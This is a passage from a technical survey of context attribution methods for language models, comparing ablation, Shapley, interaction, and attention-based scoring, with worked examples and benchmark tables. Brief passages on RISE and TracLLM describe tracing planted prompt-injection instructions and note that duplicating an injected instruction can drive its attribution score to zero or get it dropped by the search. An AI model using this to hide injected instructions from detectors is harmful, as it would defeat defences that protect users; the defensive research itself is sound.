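The linear fit gets worse with more copies. Suppose five sentences state the same fact and any one of them is enough, so the logit is −4 if all five are missing and 2 otherwise. Leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of 0. A sentence changes the logit only if the other four are all absent, which happens in one of 16 equally likely combinations, so the linear fit gives each sentence a weight of 6/16, or 0.375. The five weights sum to 1.875, although the five sentences together raise the logit by 6, and R² falls to 0.16.

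The uniform linear weight is the Banzhaf value, which counts every subset of the other sources equally. The Shapley value instead gives equal total weight to each subset size. Anywhere from zero to four of the other copies can be present, which makes five sizes, so the case with none present gets a weight of 1/5 instead of 1/16. Each sentence then scores 6/5, or 1.2. The five scores sum to 6 because Shapley values always sum to the difference between the full context and the empty one. But they don't show how the sources interact either. In the two-sentence examples, each sentence has a Shapley value of 3 whether either is enough or both are needed.

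A method that never removes all five copies together gives each copy a score of zero. This affects C-LIME, which removes at most two or three units at a time. It is also a drawback of lower removal rates, which keep more of the context intact. Removing each passage with 50% probability removes all five copies in one run out of 32 on average, but at a removal rate of 20% this happens only about once in 3,000 runs. Even at 50%, a batch of 32 ablations has a 36% chance of never removing all five, which leaves the fit with no evidence that the fact mattered.

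### Copies in real documents

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often long documents repeat the facts that answers depend on. In MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of questions about reports, papers and brochures, 19.5% of the test questions required a fact that also appeared outside the location the benchmark's annotators had marked. For financial reports, in a slightly larger sample, the share was 54%, since the same figure often recurs in several statements. In a second benchmark, which supplies 15 retrieved passages and images per question, 28% of the questions had an unmarked item that stated a required fact by itself. Claude labeled the copies, and two people checked a sample. They mostly found copies that Claude had missed, so the true rates may be closer to a third.

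The researchers then covered the marked location with a gray box and asked the questions again. They used a selected set of facts and made sure the six pages supplied always included a copy. Of the answers that were correct without masking, 41% to 56%, depending on the model, stayed correct when only the marked location was covered but became wrong when every copy was covered. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the most capable of the four models, 94% of the correct answers stayed correct with the marked location covered, and 53% with every copy covered. Some of that 53% stayed correct because the fact was still visible in a figure or logo.

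Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on the same pages with a small text model, using 128 ablations. The best-ranked marked block had an average rank of 2.7 when the fact had no copies and 13.0 when it did, and its score was about a third as high with copies. A reader who checked only the top five blocks would therefore often miss the source of a fact that had copies. All the copies together scored about as much as a single block without copies, which roughly fits the two-sentence example, where each copy gets half of the full effect.

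Repetition between documents can be less obvious. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) tested it on 51 of HotpotQA's multi-document questions, using Qwen-3 8B and removing each of two supporting passages alone and then both together. The answers' word overlap with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.21 and 0.19 for the single removals and by 0.49 for the joint one. In seven of the 51 cases, neither removal alone did any harm but the joint removal did. Either passage was therefore enough in those cases, perhaps because the model could fill in the rest from its training. *CUE-R* calls these passages complementary and "jointly necessary", but if the model had needed both, removing either one would have changed the answer.

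### Whether copies deserve credit

The scores for copies also depend on what the user wants a score to mean. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that repetition should earn nothing. In their example, two people tell a traveler to turn left. If an explanation credits both, it suggests that two independent sources were needed, when the second only repeated the first. Their method, RISE, scores a source by how much information it gives about the output beyond what the rest of the context already gives. In symbols, the unnormalized score is the conditional mutual information

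I(Cᵢ; T | all other sources)

where Cᵢ is the source and T is the model's output. RISE then divides each score by the sum of all the scores.

They say that the explanation should mainly credit the first person. But by their own result for exact duplicates, if the two pieces of advice are identical, each adds nothing to the other and both score zero. The definition doesn't favor the one that came first. This is awkward for one of the uses that Sengupta and colleagues propose, detecting malicious instructions hidden in retrieved text, because an attacker who planted the same instruction twice would bring the score of both copies to zero.

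RISE and leave-one-out both measure whether a source is irreplaceable. The Shapley value divides the effect of a repeated fact among its copies, which makes more sense for paying publishers or finding every place where an error occurs. None of these scores can show which copy the model used. As Yuan and colleagues point out, if two regions state the same fact, the results of covering either or both don't depend on which one the model used.

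### Surrogates with interaction terms

A surrogate can represent repetition and dependence if it includes terms for combinations of sources. Let sᵢ be 1 if source i is present and −1 if it is absent. The two examples become

either is enough: g = 0.5 + 1.5s₁ + 1.5s₂ − 1.5s₁s₂

both needed: g = −2.5 + 1.5s₁ + 1.5s₂ + 1.5s₁s₂

This is a *Fourier representation*, and any function of present and absent sources has one. The terms for single sources are identical in the two formulas, and doubling their coefficients gives the Banzhaf value of 3. The formulas differ in the constant and in the sign of the last term, the *interaction*. A linear surrogate leaves the interaction out. Here a negative interaction means the sentences repeat each other, and a positive one means they complement each other.

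Listing every possible term is difficult because a context of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs and about 152,000 triples. *SPEX* avoids this by assuming that only a few terms matter and that each involves only a few sources. It chooses its ablations with an error-correcting code, the kind engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. Each important combination produces a recognizable pattern in the measured outputs, which a decoding algorithm uses to identify the sources involved. The method can fail when these assumptions do not hold.

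The SPEX tests used Llama-3.2-3B on HotpotQA, with sentences as sources, and on DROP, with words as sources. They also used DistilBERT, a smaller classifier, on film reviews, again with words as sources. For long inputs, SPEX's surrogate reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% better than methods that score each source separately, such as LIME and SHAP. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, human annotators had marked three as necessary for the answer, and SPEX ranked those three as the most important triple. This is encouraging, although the annotators judged which sentences support the answer, not which ones the model used.

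The main drawback of SPEX is that it needs many model runs, about 20,000 for 100 sources and combinations of up to five. *ProxySPEX* reduces this roughly tenfold by exploiting the fact that when a combination of sources matters, the smaller combinations within it usually matter too. In samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, this held for more than 80% of the smaller combinations formed by leaving out one source.

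ProxySPEX works in three main steps:

1. Run the model on random ablations, as ContextCite does.
2. Fit *gradient-boosted trees* to the outputs. A decision tree predicts the output through a series of yes-or-no questions about which sources are present, and boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors that remain.
3. Convert the trees into a Fourier representation and keep the largest terms. About 200 were enough in the tests.

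A decision tree can exactly represent the example in which either sentence is enough, by checking whether the first sentence is present and, if not, whether the second is. The method suits interactions that build up from smaller ones, and in simulations it did worse on other kinds.

The tests used α · n · log₂(n) runs per example, where n is the number of sources and α was 2, 4, 6 or 8. The HotpotQA tests used Llama-3.1-8B on examples of 64 to 128 sentences, so each example took between about 770 and 7,200 runs. The other tasks were DROP, film reviews and matching images to captions. Averaged over the tasks, ProxySPEX reproduced the outputs about 15% to 25% better than LASSO. LASSO's accuracy stopped improving as the number of runs grew, as expected of a misspecified model, while ProxySPEX's kept rising.

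These gains probably overstate the benefit for an ordinary question about a document. HotpotQA and DROP are meant to require combining facts, and only the HotpotQA test used whole sentences as sources. Even there, the smallest setting took at least 24 times as many runs as ContextCite's 32. A list of 200 interactions is also harder to read than a ranking of sentences, and less useful to most people.

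Even these methods have difficulty when a passage has many copies. In the five-copy example, the Fourier representation spreads the effect over 31 terms, each with a coefficient of only about 0.19. No surrogate can learn the effect from ablations that never remove all five copies together.

### Shapley values for retrieved documents

Shapley values are more practical for whole documents than for sentences, because there are fewer subsets to run. Five documents have 32 subsets and ten have 1,024. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) run every subset if there are few documents and otherwise sample ten subsets per document, so ten documents take 100 runs. They then apply Kernel SHAP to many random selections from these runs and average the results. In their tests, this came closer to the exact Shapley values than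 a single fit did, without further model runs. They leave out a step of Kernel SHAP that assumes independent inputs, because retrieved documents often overlap.

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MAXSHAPLEY*, want to pay publishers for their contributions to AI-generated search answers. They note that leave-one-out gives too little credit to sources that provide the same evidence. Their method has a language model break the answer into key points and rate how well each document supports each point. A set of documents is worth

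U(I) = Σ wⱼ · max vᵢⱼ

where vᵢⱼ is document i's support for point j, wⱼ is the weight of that point, and the maximum is over the documents in the set I. This is the either-is-enough formula with degrees of support, and its exact Shapley values are easy to compute. Suppose two documents support a point with ratings of 1.0 and 0.6. They share the first 0.6 equally, and the better one keeps the remaining 0.4, so they get 0.7 and 0.3.

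MaxShapley needs no ablations once the ratings exist. On 100 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset of two-step questions, the documents it ranked highest closely matched human relevance labels (Jaccard index 0.88). It used 5.4% of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values with a judge rating each regenerated answer. Kernel SHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley to reach similar agreement.

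However, the formula assumes that documents never depend on each other within a key point. If a point follows only from two documents together, each may get a low rating on its own. The ratings also measure support, so a document that states the fact gets a share even if the model didn't use it. Worledge and colleagues call this corroborative attribution. It may be acceptable for paying publishers, but it doesn't show what the model relied on.

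TokenShapley, the method of Xiao and colleagues, also computes exact Shapley values by replacing the language model with a simpler predictor. For every token in the context, it stores a numerical representation of the words before it in its sentence. To explain a token in the answer, it finds the places in the context where the preceding words are most similar to those before the answer token. The predictor then outputs the token that came next at the closest of these places. A context token's Shapley value is its average contribution to making this prediction correct, and a sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' values.

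The computation grows linearly with the number of context tokens when the method uses a single nearest neighbor, as in the experiments, and quadratically when it uses more. Neither setting requires rerunning the language model on ablated contexts, but the values are exact only for the nearest-neighbor stand-in. A context token can receive positive credit only if it matches the answer token exactly, so the method may give too little credit to a passage that the model paraphrased.

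On Natural Questions, TokenShapley's top five sentences had an F1 score of 0.417, barely above ContextCite's 0.412 with 256 ablations. On news summaries, removing TokenShapley's top sentences lowered the log-probability by 1.01 for Llama-3-8B and 1.33 for Mistral-7B, while removing those chosen by ContextCite with 64 ablations lowered it by 1.38 and 1.48. TokenShapley therefore looks better at locating matching words than at predicting the effect of removing text.

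### Whether a linear fit is good enough

One argument for linear surrogates is that most statements depend on only a few sources, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues found, which leaves little room for complicated interactions. Similarly, when Randl and colleagues used ten short passages per question, a few passages had high Shapley values and the rest clustered near a low level. In a smaller test with five passages per question, LIME and the Shapley methods were about equally good at identifying the influential text. The modest gain from adding interactions also suggests that LASSO captures much of the model's behavior, even on tasks chosen for their complexity.

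But the effects of a few relevant sources aren't necessarily additive. In the example where either sentence is enough, only two of the 98 sentences might matter, yet the linear fit would still leave a third of the variance unexplained. The count by Cohen-Wang and colleagues also misses repeated facts.

A high rank correlation doesn't rule out repetition either. In both two-sentence examples, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual logits is 0.82, about the same as the median of 0.81 that Cohen-Wang and colleagues found for Natural Questions. This similarity doesn't show that the typical answer there involved repetition.

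The linear fit is a reasonable first pass for a single article that says most things once. It is riskier for financial reports, search results on one news event, or questions that combine several documents. In those cases, a few extra runs can test the highest-scoring sources for interactions. For sources A and B, with everything else left in place, we calculate

interaction = logit(full) − logit(without A) − logit(without B) + logit(without both)

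The result is −6 if either sentence alone is enough, 6 if both are needed, and 0 if their effects add up. Testing all ten pairs among the top five sources takes 16 runs.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) provides some evidence that interaction scores can identify such cases. It describes a classifier trained on text with invented words whose roles were known. One word decided a category alone, two were interchangeable, and two worked only together. A Shapley interaction index, which averages the quantity above over many contexts, sorted the words into the right types with an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. A Bayesian decomposition scored only 0.30. The experiment used single words and a classifier, so the index may do less well on passages and generated answers.

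The 16-run test can't detect three or more copies, because removing any two leaves at least one in place. It also misses copies whose scores are too low to reach the top five. In either case, a user can take a high-scoring sentence, search the context for other passages that state the same fact, and treat them as one source. The combined source gets the full score of 6, however many copies it contains.

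Yuan and colleagues automated this search with a model that reads candidate passages and checks whether each one states the fact by itself. Masking the passages it found had 78% of the effect of masking every annotated copy, while masking a similar amount of unrelated text had almost no effect. The search missed about half of the pages with copies. Masking every block that contained the same key words or numbers removed the fact at least as thoroughly, but it covered three times as much of the page. This is because a figure such as "41%" often recurs with a different meaning.

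## Getting the scores with fewer model calls

Every method that measures ablations must run the model many times, and the computation grows quickly with the length of the context. Leave-one-out takes one run per source, plus one with the full context. Doubling the number of sentences doubles the number of runs and makes each run about twice as long, so the computation roughly quadruples. For the 98-sentence Antarctic article, the 98 ablations process 97 sentences each, or 9,506 in total. ContextCite with 32 ablations processes about 49 sentences per run, or 1,568 in total, which is much less but still a lot for a service that answers questions all day. In *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces statements back through several turns of a conversation with an AI agent, each ContextCite call took 64 runs over the conversation, while methods based on attention took one.

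### Reusing computation, narrowing the search and using a smaller model

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts for approximating leave-one-out scores. The first changes the scores only by tiny rounding differences. A language model's internal results for a token depend only on the tokens before it, so removing the 60th sentence leaves the results for the first 59 unchanged. AttriBoT stores these results from the full run and recomputes only what follows the removed sentence. This cuts the number of sentences the model processes from 9,506 to 4,753, and in practice made leave-one-out about 1.6 times as fast. ContextCite would gain little from the same trick, because a random ablation usually removes one of the first few sentences.

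The second shortcut is to score paragraphs first. AttriBoT scores each paragraph by removing it, keeps the paragraphs with the highest scores, and discards the rest. It then runs leave-one-out on the sentences that remain. Suppose a document has ten paragraphs of ten sentences, and we keep two. The first stage takes ten runs of 90 sentences and the second takes 20 runs of 19, so the model processes 1,280 sentences in total. Leave-one-out on the whole document would take 9,900.

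This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA with Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation between the two was 0.97. But AttriBoT measures the final scores in a shortened context, so a sentence can look more important than it was in the original prompt if a discarded paragraph contained something that could partly replace it. MExGen instead keeps the low-scoring units in place when it splits the others.

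The third shortcut is to replace the model with a smaller one from the same family. The small model reads the large model's answer and computes how probable that answer is with and without each source. Scores from a 70-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those from an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter Llama. The squared correlations, 0.88 and 0.77, are well above the median of 0.45 that Chlenski and colleagues found between different models. The results were somewhat worse when Liu and colleagues used a small model from a different family.

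A small model may also need a sentence for a fact that the large model can produce without it. One safeguard is to use the small model to select candidate sources and the large model to score them. The ten sources that the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored highest included 85% of those that stood out for the large model.

Liu and colleagues tested these shortcuts on about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, with contexts of roughly 40 to 50 sources. For each question, they identified the sources with exceptionally high exact leave-one-out scores and checked how high each method ranked them. The combined shortcuts were more than 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out and about 30 times as fast as generating the answer, and they still ranked these sources better than earlier attribution methods did. AttriBoT matched ContextCite's accuracy with a small fraction of the compute. With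 Qwen 2.5 72B, however, adding up attention weights did unexpectedly well for the compute it used, and AttriBoT did not always beat it.

The comparison with ContextCite is not entirely fair because it measures accuracy by agreement with leave-one-out scores. If ContextCite assigns credit to two copies of a fact and leave-one-out assigns none, the credit counts as an error. The speed figures don't have this problem, nor does a second test, on HotpotQA, where a 300-fold speedup reduced agreement with human-marked sentences by only about 10%.

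*TracLLM* (2025) takes narrowing further, searching contexts of around 200 texts for the K texts that contributed most to an output, for example a planted instruction that made the model write "Pwned!". It repeatedly halves the set of texts until there are more than K groups. It then scores the groups, keeps the K highest-scoring ones, halves each of them, and repeats until only single texts remain.

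With 200 texts and K set to 5, the search starts with eight groups of 25. It scores those eight and then at most ten groups in each of five further rounds, so it needs at most 58 group scores instead of 200 individual ones. Doubling the number of texts adds one round. The search can use different attribution methods to score the groups, and *TracLLM* adds ways to denoise and combine the scores to make them more accurate.

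The search can't recover a group once it has dropped it. If two copies of a planted instruction fall into different groups, leave-one-out scores both groups near zero in the first round, and the search may drop both. The scoring method therefore matters more here than in an ordinary ranking, where a low-scoring text stays on the list.

### Predicting ablation effects from attention

A model computes attention weights whenever it writes an answer, so using them requires no ablations. Each layer has several *attention heads*, and each head decides separately how much weight to give every earlier token. The usual approach is to average over all the heads, which works well for some models and badly for others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn how much to trust each head. In their method, AT2, the score of a source s is

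score(s) = Σ θₕ · aₕ(s)

The sum is over every head in every layer. Here aₕ(s) is the attention from head h to the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the statement, and θₕ is that head's learned coefficient.

Suppose one head gives 0.6 of its attention to the McMurdo sentence and 0.1 to the heading "Ice shelves", while a second head gives 0.1 to the sentence and 0.5 to the heading. Averaging the heads produces a near tie, 0.35 to 0.30. If AT2 has learned a coefficient of 5 for the first head and 0 for the second, the sentence scores 3 and the heading scores 0.5.

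The coefficients come from ablations of other prompts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and made 32 random ablations of each, hiding each token with probability one half. For each ablation, they measured the logit of a sentence from the model's original response and added up the scores of the tokens still visible. They then adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between these sums and the logits within each example. Correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, so AT2's scores can rank sources but don't show how far the logit would fall if one were hidden.

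Training AT2 takes about 64,000 model runs, once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half as long as a single run, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. ContextCite, at 32 ablations per answer, uses as many runs as AT2's training after about 2,000 answers.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with ContextCite's procedure at 32, 64, 128 and 256 ablations. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on four datasets of news summaries and questions. They measured the fall in log-probability after removing the five highest-scoring sources, and the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which compares the predicted and measured effects of random ablations. AT2 did about as well as ContextCite's procedure with a substantial number of ablations, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention performed poorly. Training AT2 on general instructions worked about as well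 as training it on the task itself, and coefficients learned from single tokens also worked for sentences.

These results show that a weighted sum of attention can predict the effects of ablations, but not whether attention explains how the model reached its answer. AT2 also has no equivalent of ContextCite's held-out check for a particular answer unless the user runs some ablations.

### Estimating every single removal at once

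Unlike these shortcuts, the sketching algorithm that Liaw and colleagues published in November 2026 guarantees a given accuracy for leave-one-out scores, under one assumption about the model. It first makes deletion gradual by giving each token a *downweight* w between 0 (fully present) and 1 (deleted). Every attention head multiplies the token's attention weight by 1 − w, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. If a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, setting w to 0.5 for the first token makes all three weights 1/3. Setting it to 1 makes them 0, 0.5 and 0.5, exactly as if the first token were gone but the others had kept their positions. To score a sentence or passage, the algorithm gives all its tokens the same downweight.

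The log-probability of the answer is now a smooth function φ of the downweights, and we can write it as a Taylor series around the intact context:

φ(w) = φ(0) + Σ bᵢwᵢ + Σ Aᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ + …

The coefficients bᵢ describe how the log-probability starts to change as source i fades. The coefficients Aᵢⱼ describe curvature and interactions between pairs, and later terms involve three or more factors. To delete only source i, we set wᵢ to 1 and all the other downweights to 0, which leaves

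φ(without i) = φ(0) + bᵢ + Aᵢᵢ + higher-order terms

A single gradient calculation, the kind used in training, gives every bᵢ exactly. But the gradient alone can badly underestimate the effect of deleting a source. If the log-probability changes by −0.5w − 1.5w² as a source fades from w = 0 to w = 1, deleting the source lowers it by 2, while the gradient at w = 0 predicts a drop of 0.5.

Calculating all the other coefficients is impractical, because 1,000 tokens have a million second-order coefficients and a billion third-order ones. Leave-one-out needs only the entries whose indices are all the same, such as A₁₁ and A₂₂. The algorithm estimates these by differentiating the gradient along random directions. For the second-order terms, this gives the product of the matrix A and a random vector g without computing all of A. Multiplying each entry of the product by the matching entry of g then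 estimates the diagonal.

Take a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, −1), whose diagonal is 2 and −1:

- With g = (1, 1), the product is (3, 0), and multiplying by g gives (3, 0).
- With g = (1, −1), the product is (1, 2), and multiplying by g gives (1, −2).

The average is (2, −1), the diagonal. The off-diagonal entries, which represent interactions between sources, cancel out on average but make each estimate noisy. The actual algorithm draws its directions from complex numbers, because real numbers don't work for the higher orders. Each calculation, called a *sketch*, covers all the sources and several orders at once. The algorithm averages many sketches after dropping the most extreme values. It also estimates how noisy each source's result is, and runs the model directly for the noisiest ones.

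The guarantee depends on *stability*, which limits the size of the Taylor coefficients:

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ for every B > 0 and every order r ≥ 1

T⁽ʳ⁾ is the collection of coefficients of order r, and ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With B = 4, the limit shrinks by a factor of 4 with each order, so a few orders are enough. Stability also limits the total noise across all sources, so only a limited number of them can be noisy enough to need a direct run. The number of model calls therefore doesn't depend on the length of the context.

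For a stable model, the algorithm estimates every leave-one-out value to within an error proportional to ε, using a number of calls of order

min(n, √log(1/ε) / ε)

where n is the number of sources. An earlier technique, which Sam Gunn developed for attributing predictions to training data, would need on the order of log(n)/ε² calls, because it differentiates the output instead of the gradient and so gets noisier estimates.

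Liaw and colleagues also proved that no algorithm that treats the model as a black box returning values and derivatives can do better by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses functions that consist only of second-order terms with random coefficients, so the leave-one-out values are the diagonal of a random matrix. Each call reveals only a couple of products of this matrix with chosen vectors. After too few calls, at least half of the diagonal entries are still partly random, and some estimate will probably be far off. The result doesn't rule out faster algorithms that exploit the structure of the network or that work only on easier functions.

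A bound of this kind leaves out constant factors, and the ones in the proof are large. For ε = 1/16 and a 99% chance of success, the proof requires about 19,100 sketches and 360 direct runs. The algorithm would then beat plain leave-one-out only for contexts of more than about 19,500 sources. Such constants are usually much larger than necessary in practice, but experiments are needed to measure the difference.

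The published experiment provides little evidence about this. Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct one prompt with 12 short passages and asked what color a heat-sensitive coating turns. Only the seventh passage contained the answer, blue. That passage stood out in the gradient, so they calculated its effect directly and used sketches for the other 11. In 128 trials of eight sketches each, the estimates varied less than those from the earlier technique. The size of the coefficients also fell over the first four orders, as stability requires.

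The sketches therefore only had to estimate the effects of 11 irrelevant passages. Liaw and colleagues did not test long contexts, other prompts or larger models, or compare the method with ContextCite. They call the experiments "extremely minimal" and note that 12 direct runs may well be faster. Even a perfect version would miss the model's reliance on repeated passages, as leave-one-out does.

### Jevidence

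*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) also learns from ablations and then uses only attention to get the scores. The method is for System One models, which are language models adapted to choose from a fixed list of answers without writing any text. Such models became popular after the release of Jev in September 2026. Their main attraction is speed, and a hundred extra runs per explanation would cancel that out.

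Jevidence learns from leave-one-out scores, which here measure how much the probability of the chosen answer falls when one sentence or table row is removed. It has two coefficients for each attention head, one for the attention from the last position in the prompt and one for the average attention from several positions just before it. Cheng and colleagues trained these coefficients on 44,747 questions, mostly about short texts, again by maximizing a correlation.

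They tested the method on 3,279 questions from seven datasets in which human annotators had marked the evidence for the correct answer. The table shows how often, in percent, each method's top choice was a marked passage. The two Jeff models are versions of Gemma and Qwen fine-tuned to make decisions, and the other two are ordinary language models instructed to pick an answer.

| Method | Extra runs per question | Jeff-1.1-Large (Gemma) | Gemma-4-31B | Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
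|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jevidence | 0 | 90.3 | 88.9 | 85.1 | 77.9 |
| ContextCite | 128 | 86.4 | 79.2 | 87.1 | 81.2 |
| LIME | 32 | 78.9 | 66.2 | 79.4 | 71.6 |
| Leave-one-out | one per passage | 78.4 | 62.9 | 80.4 | 73.2 |
| Kernel SHAP | 32 | 62.6 | 54.4 | 62.2 | 54.0 |
| AT2 | 0 | 54.9 | 41.5 | 67.3 | 45.3 |
| Random choice | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

Jevidence came first on six of the eight models in the full comparison, and ContextCite on the two large Qwen models. Jevidence added 2% to 7% to the time of a decision, while ContextCite took 68 to 88 times as long and leave-one-out 33 to 36 times. ContextCite had four times as many runs as LIME or Kernel SHAP, so the table doesn't show which of those three would be best with the same number of runs.

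Jevidence can also be sensitive to its settings. On financial reports, with Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B, it scored 69.3% when it averaged attention over eight positions and 93.5% when it averaged over seven. ContextCite scored 96.6%.

AT2's low scores are weak evidence of how it performs on written answers. It normally uses attention from the words of the response, but these models don't write a response, so Cheng and colleagues had it use attention from only the last position of the prompt. When they turned AT2 into Jevidence step by step, the average score rose from 46.8% to 85.4%. Training on leave-one-out effects instead of random ablations added 7 points, and using attention from the earlier positions added 20.

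Jevidence can beat leave-one-out, even though it learned from leave-one-out scores, because the test is corroborative, meaning that a marked passage counts as correct even if the model didn't use it. On questions where removing a single marked passage clearly lowered the probability of the answer, Jevidence led by only 1.2 points for Jeff-1.1-Large and 4.6 for Gemma-4-31B. It led by 20 to 42 points on the other questions, where the evidence was repeated elsewhere, several marked passages mattered only together, or the model didn't need the document.

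If the model didn't need the document, pointing to the marked passage helps the reader but misreports what the model relied on. If the evidence was repeated, Jevidence may have found a passage that the model used but leave-one-out missed. The test can't distinguish these cases, so Jevidence is well supported as a way to find evidence quickly but much less well supported as a substitute for ablation.

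### What each method costs and requires

Jevidence's training scores took about 424,000 model runs to produce, compared with 64,000 for AT2, although Jevidence's training texts were short. Jevidence makes up for those runs after about 3,300 questions if the alternative is ContextCite with 128 ablations per question.

| Method | Model calls per explanation | Access to the model | Training | Guarantee |
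|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One per source, plus one | Token probabilities | None | Exact for single removals |
| ContextCite | Usually 32 to 256 | Token probabilities | None | Few runs are enough if effects are sparse and add up |
| AttriBoT | Varies; up to 300 times less computation than leave-one-out | Token probabilities, from the model or a smaller relative; stored results for caching | None | Caching is exact apart from rounding; the other shortcuts have none |
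| TracLLM | Grows with the logarithm of the number of texts | Depends on how it scores groups | None | Depends on how it scores groups |
| AT2 | Less than half of one run | Attention weights | About 64,000 runs per model | None |
| Sketching | At most of order √log(1/ε)/ε, each costlier than a normal run | Gradients and control over attention | None | Error proportional to ε if the model is stable |
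| Jevidence | No extra runs | Attention weights | About 424,000 runs per model, on short texts | None |

Users of a closed model that returns only text can't apply AT2, Jevidence or sketching to it directly. AttriBoT's smaller model might still work, because it needs only the finished answer and the context. However, Liu and colleagues validated the substitution only on open models, and most companies that sell closed models don't release a smaller model from the same family. Anyone who uses an unrelated open model instead should first run a few dozen context ablations on the closed model and check the scores against how its answers change.

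## Testing the scores by removing text again

The usual way to test attribution scores is to remove the sources a method ranks highest, rerun the model, and measure how far the probability of the statement falls. The standard tests differ in how much text they remove and what they compare, and they can rank the same two methods differently.

Suppose someone asks when a city's longest bridge opened, and the model answers "1932". The context has three sentences. A and B both state that the bridge opened in 1932, and C states that it is the longest in the city. The answer has these probabilities:

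| Sentences kept | Probability of "1932" |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.80 |
| C and one of A and B | 0.70 |
| A and B | 0.40 |
| Only A or only B | 0.35 |
| Only C | 0.05 |
| None | 0.02 |

Leave-one-out gives C a score of 0.69 and each copy of the date only 0.13, because the model can still find the date when one copy is missing. A linear fit to the logits of all eight possible contexts, as in ContextCite but without the penalty, reverses the order, giving each copy 1.95 and C 1.42.

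### The standard tests

Cohen-Wang and colleagues defined two tests for ContextCite. The first is the *top-k drop*:

top-k drop = log p(full context) − log p(context without the k highest-scoring sources)

The better method depends on k. With k = 1, leave-one-out removes C, and log p, where p is the probability of the statement, drops by log 0.80 − log 0.40 = 0.69. The linear fit removes one copy of the date, and the drop is only 0.13. With k = 2, leave-one-out removes C and one copy, for a drop of 0.83, while the linear fit removes both copies, for a drop of 2.77.

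The second test, the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), uses the scores of all the sources. The tester draws m random ablations and predicts the effect of each by adding up the scores of the sources it keeps:

LDS = ρ( [f(v₁), …, f(vₘ)], [τ · v₁, …, τ · vₘ] )

Here v₁ to vₘ are the ablation vectors, f(v) is the measured probability of the statement, τ · v is the sum of the scores of the sources kept, and ρ is the rank correlation. In the bridge example, using all eight contexts as ablations, LDS is 0.93 for the linear fit and 0.85 for leave-one-out. Leave-one-out does worse mainly because it ranks the context with only C above the one with both copies of the date.

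Another common pair of tests comes from work on classifiers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits both to DeYoung and colleagues:

comprehensiveness = p(full context) − p(context without the top k sources)

sufficiency = p(full context) − p(only the top k sources)

A good selection has high comprehensiveness, because the model needs those sources, and sufficiency near zero, because the model needs no others. With k = 2, the linear fit's choice of both copies has a comprehensiveness of 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 and a sufficiency of 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. Leave-one-out's choice of C and one copy has a comprehensiveness of 0.45 and a sufficiency of 0.10. The linear fit does better on comprehensiveness because it selected every copy of the date, while leave-one-out does better on sufficiency because it selected one copy of everything the model needed.

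### ContextCite's first benchmark

Cohen-Wang and colleagues published the first benchmark results for ContextCite in 2024. They used up to 1,000 examples each from TyDi QA, HotpotQA and the CNN and Daily Mail articles, with responses by Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. For each response sentence, they measured LDS and the top-k drop for k = 1, 3 and 5, using 32 to 256 ablations for ContextCite.

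They compared it with four other methods:

- leave-one-out
- attention, averaged over all heads and layers and added up over the tokens of each source
- gradients, which show how sensitive the log-probability of the response is to small changes in a source's embeddings
- similarity between the embeddings of the source and the statement

With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all the baselines. At k = 1 it could at best tie with leave-one-out, which scores each source by the drop from removing that source alone. Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so it should first be checked against some ablations before being used on a new model.

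ContextCite also did best on Mistral-7B and, in a smaller test with 32 ablations, on Llama-3-70B. These results are less informative about how it compares with other methods that run ablations, because leave-one-out was the only such method among the four it was compared with.

### A rerun with newer models

In July 2026, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller repeated both tests in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They used the same three datasets and compared ContextCite with AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for ContextCite and the second for AttriBoT.

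| Model and dataset | LDS | Top-1 drop | Top-5 drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TyDi QA | 0.97, 0.88 | 64.2, 38.9 | 126.6, 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 0.87, 0.76 | 41.7, 23.3 | 86.8, 31.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, CNN/Daily Mail | 0.94, 0.85 | 52.8, 52.5 | 155.8, 141.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, TyDi QA | 0.96, 0.94 | 61.7, 99.8 | 120.0, 146.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, HotpotQA | 0.87, 0.85 | 45.2, 92.2 | 92.2, 126.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, CNN/Daily Mail | 0.94, 0.87 | 51.9, 104.9 | 150.5, 278.3 |
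| Qwen3 32B, TyDi QA | 0.90, 0.88 | 40.9, 41.1 | 55.8, 54.6 |
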